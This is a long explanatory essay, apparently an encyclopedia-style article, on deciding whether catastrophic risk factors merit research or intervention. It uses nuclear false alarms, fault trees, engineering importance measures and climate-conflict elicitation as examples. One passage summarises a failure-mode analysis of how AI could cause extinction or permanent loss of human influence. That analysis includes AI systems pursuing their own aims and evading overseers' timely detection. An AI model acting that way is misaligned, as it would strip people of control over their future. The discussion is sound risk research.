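# How to decide whether a catastrophic risk factor is worth researching or influencing

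## What a risk factor is and what has to be decided

A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability or severity of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. Standard examples are tension between great powers, weak public institutions, and slow communication between nuclear-armed rivals. Such conditions can make a pandemic or a nuclear war more likely, or leave people less able to cope with one. Researchers, governments and charitable funders can name far more risk factors than they have time or money for, so they need a way to decide which are worth studying and which are worth trying to change.

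A risk factor differs from a direct hazard, which is an event or process that could cause a catastrophe on its own, such as an asteroid strike. Some things are both. A severe pandemic kills people directly and also weakens the governments that would have to deal with whatever comes next.

### Where the idea comes from

People who study floods and earthquakes distinguished hazards from the conditions around them long before anyone applied the distinction to human extinction. PreventionWeb's *Disasters from A to Z*, a glossary on a United Nations website, defines a disaster as a serious disruption that arises when hazardous events meet conditions of exposure (who and what stands in the way), vulnerability (how easily they come to harm) and capacity (what they can do about it). The same earthquake can therefore do little harm in one city and cause a disaster in another. Slower processes underlie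 exposure and vulnerability. UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, the vocabulary of the UN office for disaster risk reduction, calls these "underlying disaster risk drivers", or risk factors, and includes poverty, inequality, unplanned urban growth and missing regulation. PreventionWeb adds that the drivers can also affect the hazard itself, so a factor may do its harm well before any disaster begins.

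Liu, Lauta and Maas applied this vocabulary to existential risk and sorted vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from human nature or from humanity's location in space and time, some from a failure to act, and some from badly chosen actions, while people created others on purpose. The origin matters to anyone who hopes to reduce a vulnerability, because people might be able to undo one that people made.

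In February 2019 Tobias Baumann applied the idea to s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Individual scenarios for such suffering are highly speculative, and he proposed to look instead at conditions that would make many of them more likely or worse. His list, which also appears as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, has four entries:

- advanced technological capabilities, above all the ability to settle space
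- a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, whether from ignorance, competitive pressure or indifference
- inadequate security and law enforcement against actors who want to do harm
- polarisation and strongly divergent values

Baumann closed with questions for further research on each factor: how to make it less likely, how likely it is to arise, and how powerful new technologies would change it. His list omits how much the overall risk would fall if the factor went away. This omission matters because a factor can be likely and preventable but have little effect on the overall risk.

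Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, addressed the question of size in *The Precipice* (2020, pp. 175–180). His subject is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, simply defines an existential risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as something that decreases it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) restates Ord's definition more broadly, to include anything that reduces humanity's ability to respond. The two definitions are closer than they seem, because if a botched response turns a survivable pandemic into an existential one, whatever weakened the response also raised the probability of existential catastrophe. A definition needs to mention severity separately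 only when the outcome comes in degrees, as death tolls and suffering do.

### How large a factor is

Epidemiologists ask how much ill health would vanish if nobody smoked. Ord asks the same kind of question about existential risk. In an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he imagined a button that rules out any great-power war over the coming century, and asked how much lower total existential risk would then be. His measure is a subtraction:

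contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe, as things stand) − P(catastrophe, with the factor gone)

Ord guessed that the button would remove about a tenth of the total risk. He puts the total at one in six, so great-power war contributes one in sixty, or roughly 1.7 percentage points. He offers these figures as rough personal judgements, but they allow risk factors and direct risks to be compared in the same unit. Ord puts the risk from asteroids far below 1 per cent over a century, so on his figures someone who eases relations between the United States and China may be working on a bigger problem than someone who tracks asteroids, even though only the asteroid could destroy humanity by itself. He estimates that climate change poses a direct existential risk of about 0.1 per cent this century and contributes somewhere between 0.1 and 1 per cent as a risk factor.

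Contributions of this sort do not add up to the total risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a war and a failed arms treaty. Removing either one removes the whole risk, so each counts as contributing all of it, and the two contributions sum to twice the actual risk.

Real actions rarely eliminate a risk factor, as Ord's hypothetical button would. A more practical quantity is the effect on risk, which is the change in the outcome's probability when the factor moves from one stated value to another. The two values can be close together. Ord's contribution is the special case in which the factor moves from its present value to zero.

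The outcome, here the catastrophe in question, needs the same care and should be stated with a threshold and a time limit. "Existential catastrophe" is not specific enough by itself, because Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it unclear what the term means and surveyed several competing definitions, some in terms of lost potential and others in terms of lost expected value. Changing only the threshold can change a forecast by a factor of ten to a hundred, as it does in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022), a forum post that grew out of work at the charity Founders Pledge. The post gives about a 10 per cent chance, before 2100, of a great-power war that kills more people than the Second World War, and a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of one that causes extinction.

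### Conditional probability, intervention and background conditions

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true given that another is true. The probability that a fair die shows a two is 1/6, but it rises to 1/3 given that the roll is even. Both terms in Ord's subtraction are conditional probabilities, one given the world as it is and the other given a world without the factor.

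"Given" is ambiguous, though. It can mean observing that a factor has some value or intervening to give it that value. A storm is more probable when the barometer is falling, but pushing the needle back up doesn't prevent the storm.

Ord's wording moves between the two. The button in the interview is an intervention. In the book, as quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, an unsigned set of reading notes, he asks how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war", which is an observation. Someone who learned that the century would pass without such a war would also learn something about its leaders and institutions, and would lower their estimate of other risks as a result. Pressing the button leaves leaders and institutions unchanged. Knowing should therefore lower the estimate more than pressing the button, yet Ord answers "about a tenth"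 to both. The difference may be small compared with the uncertainty in his guess. Still, anyone deciding whether to act needs to estimate the effect of the button, and can't get that from a correlation between calm decades and safe ones.

In a later update to the book, posted on his website, Ord separates two ways an estimate of climate risk can fall. People lowered the risk itself by bringing emissions below the level that business as usual would have produced. Evidence about climate sensitivity (how strongly temperature responds to emissions) also lowered the estimate, but by showing that the world had been somewhat safer all along.

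Background conditions are the other circumstances that an analyst holds fixed, often without saying so, when stating a factor's effect. A dropped match greatly raises the chance of fire in a barn full of dry straw but barely changes it on wet stone. Baumann guesses that a world with all four of the risk factors on his list would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other respects can partly compensate for a single defect. If he is correct, polarisation does limited damage where somebody enforces basic rules against deliberate harm and much more where nobody does. A single estimate of polarisation's effect would then be of little use unless it specified the society it applied to.

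### Two decisions

There are two decisions to make about a risk factor, whether to influence it and whether to research it, and people often confuse them. Influencing it is worthwhile if some feasible action would change the factor and that change would lower the risk. Researching it is worthwhile if the findings would change what somebody does. Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning before choosing the value of information. *The Precipice* gives little help in dividing effort between the two. According to the reading notes on its sixth chapter, it does not address how much to invest in better risk estimates and how much in tackling the risks directly.

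A factor can be worth researching even if nobody can influence it. Climate sensitivity, for example, is a property of the planet's physics that no policy can lower. Research on it may still be very useful, because a government that learned the true value was near the top of the plausible range would have reason to cut emissions faster and build higher sea walls.

Conversely, a factor can be worth changing without further study. Wiblin and colleagues recount that Kennedy and Khrushchev found it so hard to communicate during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the delays so dangerous, that they afterwards set up a system for writing to each other directly. The remedy was cheap and clearly reduced the risk. Research could have estimated how much message delay adds to the probability of nuclear war, but it is difficult to think of a plausible result that would have justified keeping the delay.

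Great-power tension falls between these cases. poppinfresh puts the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1 to 2 per cent before 2100, which is high for this subject, but is unsure what anyone should do about it. The numerical model leaves out tension short of war because poppinfresh could not tell whether it raises or lowers the risk. Tense rivals cooperate less and rush to develop dangerous weapons, but they also develop defences and adopt more varied policies, which makes a single mistake less likely to affect every country at once. On that evidence, it would be premature to fund a programme simply because it reduces tension. Funding research into when tension does harm looks more sensible, provided a funder or a government is ready to act on the answer.

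Ord called the idea of risk factors a dangerous observation. Almost anything people already value, such as better education, plausibly lowers existential risk a little. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, spelled out the worry that people would use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Ord mentioned that even when the link to risk is real, such work may achieve little because the factor is small, or because the factor is very large but so many things affect it that one more contribution barely changes it.

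### The value of work on a factor

Both of Ord's disappointments, and most others, show up in a simple product:

value of the work = (chance that the work changes an action) × (how far that action moves the factor) × (effect on risk per unit moved)

The comparison is always with what would have happened otherwise. If a government was going to sign a treaty anyway, a campaign for the treaty did not change what the government did. For research, the first term is the chance that a finding changes someone's choice. For direct work, it is the chance that the campaign or project brings about the action it aims for.

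Ord's figures can show how the product works. Suppose the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers before 2100 is 35 per cent, which is poppinfresh's estimate, and that existential risk falls in proportion to the chance of war. Dividing Ord's 1.7 percentage points by 35 gives about 0.05 percentage points of existential risk for each percentage point of war risk. Suppose also that a research programme has a 1-in-20 chance of changing a policy, and that the change would make war one percentage point less likely. The programme's expected effect is then 0.05 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.0025 percentage points, which is a 1-in-40,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. The programme's numbers are invented and the two published estimates use different time limits, so the result should not be quoted. The example does show that even when a risk factor is large, the expected benefit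 of research on it can be much smaller.

Whether one in 40,000 is a lot depends on the effort required. Tractability is the expected progress per additional unit of effort. It corresponds to the first two terms of the product multiplied together, then divided by the effort required.

Multiplying three averages is reliable only if the terms are not correlated. Suppose rivals accept limits on their weapons only in calm years, when the limits matter least. Then the action succeeds mostly when its effect on risk is small, so the product of the averages overstates its value. A term can also be negative. According to Wiblin and colleagues, the anti-bioweapons treaty from before the Second World War directly inspired Japan's bioweapons programme, on the reasoning that weapons worth outlawing must be especially good to have.

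A risk factor can fail in three ways, and each brings some term near zero:

- Its effect is negligible. The third term is then tiny, and no amount of skill in moving the factor will make up for it.
- An easier factor makes it irrelevant. Baumann thinks that enforcing a few basic rules would plausibly help prevent the worst outcomes even among people with polarised values. If enforcement is easier to achieve than agreement, and if it does most of the job, then the third term for polarisation falls towards zero once enforcement is in place.
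- It depends too sensitively on other things to be controlled. Here the second term suffers, because the action fails to move the factor or to keep it where it was put. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility through a badly maintained pipe; after repairs the laboratory got its licence back, and another leak followed two weeks later. Where the effect changes sign with the circumstances, the third term can average out near zero as well.

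The tests below are ordered to save work, since estimating a rough upper bound on a factor's effect usually takes less effort than studying how to control it. According to the reading notes, Ord thinks there are probably only a few important risk factors. If so, most candidates should fail an early test.

1. State the factor and the outcome precisely, and map which conditions influence which.
2. Check whether the factor's effect on risk is negligible.
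3. Check whether an easier factor makes this one irrelevant.
4. Check how far the effect depends on background conditions.
5. Check whether any feasible action controls the factor. A failure here ends the case for influencing it and leaves the case for research open, as with climate sensitivity.
6. Estimate what research on the factor would change, and for whom.
7. Compare the factors that remain and divide effort among them, a step for which many funders use a framework of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

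## Stating the factor and mapping its causes and effects

Nobody can check a claim as loose as "false alarms are dangerous". It leaves open which alarms count, what they might cause, by when, and what to compare the danger with. The worry behind it is usually inadvertent nuclear war. The risk analyst Anthony Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, describes this as a war that begins when one country misreads something harmless, such as a military exercise, strange weather or a broken instrument, as a sign of attack. Someone who wants to test the claim has to add four things:

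- an outcome with a threshold: one of two nuclear-armed rivals fires at least one nuclear missile because its leaders wrongly believe that the other has attacked
- a time limit: ten years
- the factor's present value: a 30 per cent chance that a crisis between the rivals includes a serious false alarm
- a feasible alternative value: 15 per cent, which better sensors might achieve

The claim is then that lowering this chance from 30 to 15 per cent would reduce the ten-year probability of inadvertent nuclear war by a stated amount. Zero would be a poor choice for the lower value because no sensor is perfect.

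"Serious" needs a definition too. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports that from 1977 to 1983, American warning staff met between 43 and 255 times a year to look into a possible missile launch. Each year, they went on to the next level of alarm either twice or not at all. That level usually requires a second type of sensor to confirm the first. No American alarm is known to have reached the level at which the president must decide whether to launch. Depending on the definition, the number of serious false alarms could therefore be as many as 255 a year or zero.

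### An invented example

The numbers in the following example are invented. They serve to show how the tests work and are not estimates of any real risk.

P(inadvertent nuclear war within ten years) = 0.001 + c × a × k × L

- c = 0.2 is the probability that the rivals enter a crisis during the decade.
- a = 0.3 is the probability of a serious false alarm, given a crisis.
- k = 0.05 is the probability that the alarm leads to a launch, given that forces stand ready to launch on warning.
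- L is 1 if forces stand ready to launch on warning, meaning before any enemy warhead has landed, and 0 if they do not.

At present L = 1. The product is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.003, and adding 0.001 for other routes to the same outcome gives a total of 0.004, or one chance in 250. For example, a weapons depot might explode by accident, and leaders might mistake the explosion for the rival's first strike and retaliate. If better sensors cut a from 0.3 to 0.15, the total falls to 0.0025, so the effect on risk is 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points.

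Each probability is conditional on the ones before it, so a is the chance of a false alarm during a crisis rather than during an ordinary month. For simplicity, the formula allows for only one crisis and one alarm in the decade, and it assumes that leaders never act on a false alarm outside a crisis. A published model, described below, gives a reason to doubt the last assumption.

### Drawing the map

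A causal map is a diagram whose arrows show which conditions influence which, ending at the outcome. The easiest way to draw one is backwards. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, describe how safety engineers do this with a fault tree. They write the failure at the top, list the ways it could come about, then list the ways each of those could come about, and so on down. An "or" joins alternative routes and an "and" joins conditions that must all hold. In the invented formula the plus sign is an "or" and the multiplication signs are "ands". (Adding the routes counts twice the case in which both occur, but with probabilities this small the error is negligible.)

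The map should also include the factor's own causes. Past false warnings came from weather, a faulty computer chip, wild animals and a training tape loaded at the wrong time, and a remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others. A cause of the factor, such as a crisis, may also affect the outcome in some other way. According to Bruce Blair, cited in Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), *Appendix and Supplement*, the North American warning command gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions when judging an alarm. Any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis the intelligence already points to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce such a warning. The command even treated an unexplained sensor failure during a crisis as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

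The map for the example therefore needs at least these arrows:

- weather, faulty parts and human error → serious false alarm
- crisis → serious false alarm
- crisis → leaders' willingness to launch
- serious false alarm, willingness to launch and readiness to launch on warning → inadvertent nuclear war
- accidental explosion that leaders mistake for an attack → inadvertent nuclear war

The formula needs no extra terms for the two arrows that leave "crisis", because *a* and *k* already describe what happens during a crisis. The arrows would matter a great deal to someone who took the value of *a* from peacetime records.

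### A published model of inadvertent nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree to estimate the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches missiles in response to a mistaken sign of attack by the other. It excludes deliberate attacks and launches that no leader ordered. In the tree, mistaken signals come either from the kinds of false alarm that have happened before or from a nuclear terrorist attack that looks like the other country's work. The tree also separates calm periods from crises. In calm periods, two types of sensor must agree before an alarm can reach the leaders. In a crisis, one signal that operators fail to explain in time may be enough.

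It is uncertain whether leaders would ever launch in response to an alarm in calm times, so the model was run under both assumptions. The base case, "Danger Calm", allows such launches, while "Safe Calm" rules them out, as the invented example does.

The calculation resembles the example's, but uses yearly rates instead of single events. It multiplies the number of alarms of each type per year by the probability of every further condition on the way to a launch, then adds up the types. If the resulting rate is x per year, the probability of at least one launch in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). The chance that operators have not explained a signal by the time leaders must decide is e^(−w/y), where w is the time available and y is the average time an explanation takes. For Russia facing missiles from the American mainland, a central value of w is 16 minutes. If y is 3.5 minutes, about 1 per cent of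 signals remain unexplained. For a missile from a submarine near the coast, w is close to zero, and nearly all signals remain unexplained.

| Input | Range | Where the range comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis, per year | 0 to 0.06, most likely 0.02 | one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Signals that staff investigate, per year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–83 |
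| Alarms at the next level, per year | 0 or 2 | US records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to explain a signal | 1 to 6 minutes | earlier models |
| Time leaders have to decide | 0 to 25.5 minutes | earlier models |
| Chance of launch if an alarm reaches leaders in a crisis | 0 to 1, all values equally likely | no past case |
| The same in calm times | 0 to 1, low values likelier | one past case |

The one past case is from 1995, when Russian leaders considered retaliating against what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket and decided not to. To represent complete ignorance, Barrett and colleagues first treat every launch probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on that decision. This gives the density 2(1 − p), with an average of one third. They have no past case for a crisis, so the average there stays at one half. Few people who study leaders' decisions would defend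 either number as a best guess, and Barrett and colleagues say the method suits ranges better than best estimates.

They drew 10,000 sets of inputs at random from the ranges. In their June 2013 preprint, which they say differs significantly from the published article, the yearly probability of inadvertent war has a mean of 2 per cent and a median of 0.9 per cent under Danger Calm, and a mean of 1 per cent and a median of 0.3 per cent under Safe Calm. The middle 90 per cent of the Danger Calm results runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent, a factor of 350. The Danger Calm median of 0.9 per cent a year comes to almost 9 per cent over ten years, more than twenty times the total in the invented example.

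The absence of such a war from 1975 to 2012 barely narrows this estimate. If the yearly probability were u, the chance of 37 years without one would be (1 − u)^37, which drops below 5 per cent only when u exceeds about 0.08. The median is also close to the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because his estimate covers every route to nuclear war between the two countries, while the median covers only one.

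Uncertainty about four inputs contributed most to the spread in the results: the time available to decide, the number of second-level alarms per year, the chance that a signal seems to come from a land-based missile rather than a submarine, and the probability that leaders launch. The range for nuclear terrorism was very wide, but it mattered little because ordinary false alarms are so much more frequent. Ranking inputs by how much their uncertainty matters can guide research, but it can leave out a factor that would be well worth changing. For example, readiness to launch on warning could not appear on the list because it is a fixed assumption in the model.

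They changed the model and ran it again to see what an action would achieve. The Danger Calm median would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts and each believed that the other was doing so. It would fall to 0.5 per cent if both took their forces off alert half the time, without either being able to tell when the other had done so. Such comparisons are probably more reliable than the individual estimates, because an error that affects both runs partly cancels out. They also fit how people use this kind of work. Baum, one of the three, later remarked in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that decision-makers often care less about the numbers than about what they can learn from the underlying analysis.

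### Conditions a route cannot do without

Some conditions on a map are essential to a route to catastrophe, while others only make it more or less likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws this distinction in a failure-mode analysis, which examines step by step how something could go wrong and what might stop it. The paper covers how AI could contribute to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

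A factor that matters on one of their routes to catastrophe may matter little on another. An AI system that pursues its own aims has to act with some independence, for example, while a person who uses AI to do harm may need it to have very little. They say that AI that speeds up AI research could amplify risk but isn't necessary for any catastrophe, and that it could also improve defences.

One can test whether a condition is essential to a route by supposing it absent and asking whether the route survives. In the invented example, setting L to 0 closes the false-alarm route, while halving a only changes the odds. In the nuclear model, whether a crisis is essential depends on which version one believes. Under Safe Calm it is essential, and the total risk is roughly proportional to how often crises happen. Under Danger Calm about half the risk would remain without any crises. Anyone who hopes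 to reduce inadvertent war by preventing crises should therefore learn what they can about how leaders treat alarms in quiet times before refining an estimate of how often crises occur.

A formula that multiplies all the conditions together treats every condition as essential, whether or not it is, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that such a formula needs a separate justification for each route.

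The paper does not rank the assumptions by importance or quantify them. According to the paper, sensitivity analysis could do that once someone has models with measurable inputs. Until then, the paper helps people sort assumptions but not choose which to study first. It also suggests where measurement could start. Researchers cannot test extinction experimentally, but they can estimate how often an overseer detects a specified dangerous behaviour in time, and how often intervention works after timely detection. For the false-alarm route, they can measure things such as how often sensors err and how quickly operators find out why.

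### Do such maps leave out too much?

Disaster researchers object that work on catastrophic risk concentrates on hazards and neglects the people and systems they strike. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to disaster research for forecasters and effective altruists, complains that these groups tend to picture catastrophe as a single hazard striking an undifferentiated humanity at random. He imagines climate change, inequality and AI-generated misinformation driving a group of terrorists to release several engineered diseases, and humanity dying out largely because badly run governments fail to respond. Calling this "extinction from synthetic biology" would correctly identify the cause of death but hide most of the points where someone could have intervened.

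Liu and colleagues argue that blocking one path to a catastrophe may barely lower its probability if other paths also lead to it, and that a tidy technical fix can give politicians an excuse to do nothing more.

The damage a volcanic eruption does depends on its location as well as its size. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson, 2024) plotted active volcanoes against the places where world manufacturing and transport are concentrated. A fairly small eruption near one of these places could cause harm on a global scale. A causal map that included only the size of the eruption would lead researchers to overlook some of the volcanoes that matter most.

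Standard fault trees are a poor way to map cascades, in which one failure sets off the next, because they don't handle dependence between branches well. In Cooke's example, an earthquake destroys a village's only granary, and the loss leads to famine and social strife.

Better maps can address most of the objection. An analyst can include vulnerabilities, such as readiness to launch on warning or a shortage of time to decide, which was among the strongest influences in the nuclear model. For dependent failures, Beard, Rowe and Fox recommend Bayesian networks, which are maps that give each condition a table of its probability for every combination of its causes. They can therefore show one event raising the chances of several others at once. An analyst can represent a feedback loop by giving each pass its own date. For example, a communications failure today delays repairs tomorrow, and the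 delay prolongs the failure the day after. This requires many more probabilities, and where evidence is thin the modeller's initial guesses can dominate the result.

Neither set of critics proposes abandoning the study of hazards, and Liu and colleagues present their approach as a complement to it. Cooke warns that the categories in his list (hazard, exposure, vulnerability, capacity and response) overlap, and that the list is not an equation. It works well as a set of prompts for asking, at each arrow, who or what would prevent the harm, why that protection would fail, and who could limit the damage.

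Part of the objection has no good answer, because no map can list combinations of faults that nobody has thought of. Cooke summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that small faults in complex, tightly connected systems can combine in more ways than anyone could foresee. An analyst can at best reserve some probability for these unforeseen combinations, inside a term like the 0.001 in the invented example, and admit that the amount is a guess.

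### Common mistakes

It is easy to bundle several conditions into one factor, such as "tension". In the nuclear model, a crisis lets a single sensor's signal count as a serious warning, and it may also make leaders more willing to believe that warning. A rule that required two sensors to agree even in a crisis would change which signals count as serious warnings without calming anyone down. Someone who estimates the effect of "tension" as a whole can't tell how much such a rule would achieve. Splitting a factor until each part could change while the others stay the same avoids this problem. Sienicki and Sienicki give the same advice about evidence, because proof that an AI system can fail does not prove that the failure would spread or that people could not recover from it.

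Leaving out a route usually makes an action look better than it is. In the invented example, without the 0.001 for other routes, ending launch on warning would seem to eliminate the risk, when a quarter of it would remain. An action can also open a new route. If both countries came to expect distant submarine patrols, one of them might exploit that expectation to launch a surprise attack from its submarines. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the nuclear model originated, therefore called for more analysis of the effects on other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before anyone recommends either measure. A map that ends at inadvertent war leaves out that danger, so the outcome should be broad enough to include the harm an action might do.

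Routes also go missing when every story on the map begins with a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki guard against this by splitting the total in two:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

People could gradually lose their influence over the future by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, even if no catastrophe ever occurs. Dropping the last term amounts to assuming this is impossible.

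Another error is to draw a causal arrow where there is only a correlation. If records showed that false alarms cluster in years of crisis, an arrow from alarms to crises would imply that better sensors make crises rarer, but heavier military activity might cause both. As with the barometer, an arrow is correct only if changing the first factor would change the second.

A calculation by Barrett and colleagues shows how subtle the error can be. When they lower the rate of ordinary false alarms in their model, the probability of war falls by a smaller proportion. This is mainly because they estimate the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders from the number of past alarms that did not. Fewer such alarms in the record lead to a higher estimate for each alarm that remains. They varied the rates for the whole period from 1975 to 2012, so the result describes what to believe if false alarms had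 been rarer all along. Installing new sensors would not change the past record, so the reduction in risk should be closer to proportional to the reduction in false alarms.

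## Checking whether the factor's effect is negligible

An analyst can reject a factor, at least under present background conditions, if even a generous estimate of its effect on risk falls far below what the same effort could achieve elsewhere.

### Importance measures from nuclear engineering

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants face the same problem with many valves, pumps and operator actions. They model how an accident could happen and calculate how much each one contributes to the risk. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, distinguished two reasons for calculating this. One is to find the improvement that would reduce the risk most, and the other is to decide what to maintain most carefully so that the risk doesn't rise.

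The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary defines the usual measures. Let P be the current probability of the outcome, P0 its probability if a given condition never occurred, and P1 its probability if the condition were certain to occur.

- Birnbaum importance is P1 − P0, the change in the total per unit change in the condition's probability.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is (P − P0) / P, the share of the present risk that would disappear along with the condition.
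- Risk achievement worth is P1 / P, the factor by which the risk would grow if the condition were certain.
- Risk reduction worth is P / P0, the factor by which the risk would shrink without the condition.

Rausand warns in *System Reliability Theory* that definitions of these measures are not always consistent in the literature, so it is safest to give the formula with the number.

For false alarms in the invented example, P is 0.004. Without false alarms, only the other routes to war remain, so P0 is 0.001. If every crisis included a serious false alarm, P1 would be 0.001 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.011. The Birnbaum importance is 0.011 − 0.001 = 0.01, the Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.003 / 0.004 = 75 per cent, and the risk achievement worth is 0.011 / 0.004 = 2.75.

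Birnbaum importance is the most useful of these for judging an action, because multiplying it by the change in the factor gives the effect on risk. Better sensors that cut *a* by 0.15 lower the total by 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. The same calculations for the other conditions on the false-alarm route give the following:

| Condition | Present value | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth |
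|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis (c) | 0.2 | 0.015 | 75% | 4 |
| Serious false alarm (a) | 0.3 | 0.01 | 75% | 2.75 |
| Alarm leads to launch (k) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 75% | 15.25 |
| Readiness to launch on warning (L) | 1 | 0.003 | 75% | 1 |

All four conditions have the same Fussell-Vesely importance because the route can't occur without every one of them. Readiness to launch on warning has a risk achievement worth of only 1, since forces already stand ready and the condition can't get worse. Ranking the conditions by risk achievement worth would therefore put readiness last, even though ending it would remove three-quarters of the risk.

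Ord's guess that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of existential risk is in effect a Fussell-Vesely importance. A share like this depends on everything else in the model. If the other routes to inadvertent war had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the share due to false alarms would drop from 75 to 23 per cent, but better sensors would still lower the risk by 0.0015.

The regulator's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards similarly warned in a letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), that an incomplete treatment of fires or human performance distorts a model's importance measures. The committee preferred to calculate directly how a decision would change the frequency of core damage, and to use importance measures where that calculation is difficult.

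A factor can also affect risk in the opposite direction from the one expected. *Development of Importance Measures Reflecting the Risk Triplet* (2025) describes a simulated water tank in which a backup pump's failure to start had a negative Fussell-Vesely importance. The failure made the tank less likely to run dry, because the water level stopped changing and the valve no longer had to operate. The paper's main criticism of the standard measures is that they count only how often an accident happens, not how soon it happens or how much harm it does.

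### A small cause of false alarms

Solar storms can disturb radar and satellites, so they belong on the causal map as one source of false alarms. Suppose, again using an invented figure, complete protection against them would lower *a* from 0.300 to 0.299. The total would then fall by 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, from 0.00400 to 0.00399. Halving all false alarms would lower it by 0.0015, or 150 times as much.

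Before dropping a contributor, engineers repeat the calculation with pessimistic numbers. The NRC distinguishes a conservative analysis, whose assumptions are less favourable than the analyst expects, from a bounding analysis, whose assumptions are as bad as they can be. If the contributor hardly matters even then, the analyst may leave it out. In a bounding analysis of solar storms, a crisis is certain (c = 1) and every serious false alarm leads to a launch (k = 1). Protection against storms would then lower the total by 0.001, which is still less than better sensors would lower it with the ordinary numbers. With the pessimistic numbers, better sensors would lower it by 0.15.

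The bound depends on knowing roughly what proportion of false alarms storms cause. Someone without a rough estimate should check the alarm records first, which is much less work than modelling a war.

A factor can also seem negligible just because someone has defined it narrowly. If serious false alarms had 300 separate causes, each as small as solar storms, every one of them would fail the test, yet together they would account for three-quarters of the risk. ACRS made the same point about plant components, which may be significant as a group even if each is insignificant. A good causal map requires splitting a factor into parts, so the whole needs to be tested as well as the parts. In this case the whole is also the better target, because a new sensor may deal with dozens of causes at once.

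### Small compared with what

If the war would kill a billion people, protection against solar storms that lowers its probability by 0.00001 would prevent 10,000 deaths in expectation. We wouldn't call a vaccine that saved 10,000 lives negligible, so we should call this protection negligible only if the same money and people could do far more good elsewhere. For example, if they could halve false alarms, they would prevent 1.5 million deaths in expectation.

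That comparison assumes similar costs. Protection against storms does 1/150 as much good as better sensors, but if it costs 1/300 as much, it does twice as much good per dollar. Before rejecting a factor, an analyst should ask whether some very cheap action could influence it. For example, requiring operators to check the space-weather forecast before they pass on an alarm might cost almost nothing.

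Nuclear regulation shows how hard it is to replace this comparison with a fixed threshold. In one scheme that ACRS described, a component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2, or if the former exceeds 0.1 or the latter exceeds 100. Other schemes use different numbers, and the committee said that nobody knew how these choices related to the frequency of core damage. Solar storms, with a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.0025, would fall below the 0.005 cut-off regardless of how severe the outcome was or how much the remedy cost.

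### Climate as a driver of armed conflict

Researchers seldom have a formula for a real factor's effect. When the evidence conflicts, they can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for probabilities. *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan et al., 2019) used this method to assess whether climate affects armed conflict, a question that had divided the field for a decade. The study covered only organised armed conflict within countries, because earlier reviews had combined events as different as suicides and world wars, whose causes have little in common.

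The organisers picked 12 experts from about 65 candidates, choosing people with different backgrounds and views, and 11 took part. Panel members writing for New Security Beat said the group included some of the people who had disagreed most loudly in the past. Each expert read a briefing book of the literature and was then interviewed for six to eight hours. The interviewers asked about extreme possibilities before best guesses, to keep a first number from anchoring the rest, and had the experts explain how they might be wrong. The group then met for two days, and some experts revised their answers afterwards.

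Each expert chose and ranked six of 16 possible drivers by their influence on conflict over the past century. The highest-ranked four were low socioeconomic development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. Climate ranked low on this list but first on a second list of the drivers whose influence is most uncertain. The experts' best estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, and every expert's uncertainty range included 10 per cent.

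They also estimated how often climate had substantially raised the risk of conflict, with severe and widespread impacts. The average answer was 5 per cent of conflicts to date, with individual answers from 0 to 15 per cent. For a world about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, they gave an average probability of 13 per cent that climate would substantially raise the risk compared with today. At about 4°C, the average was 26 per cent, with individual answers from 10 to 50 per cent.

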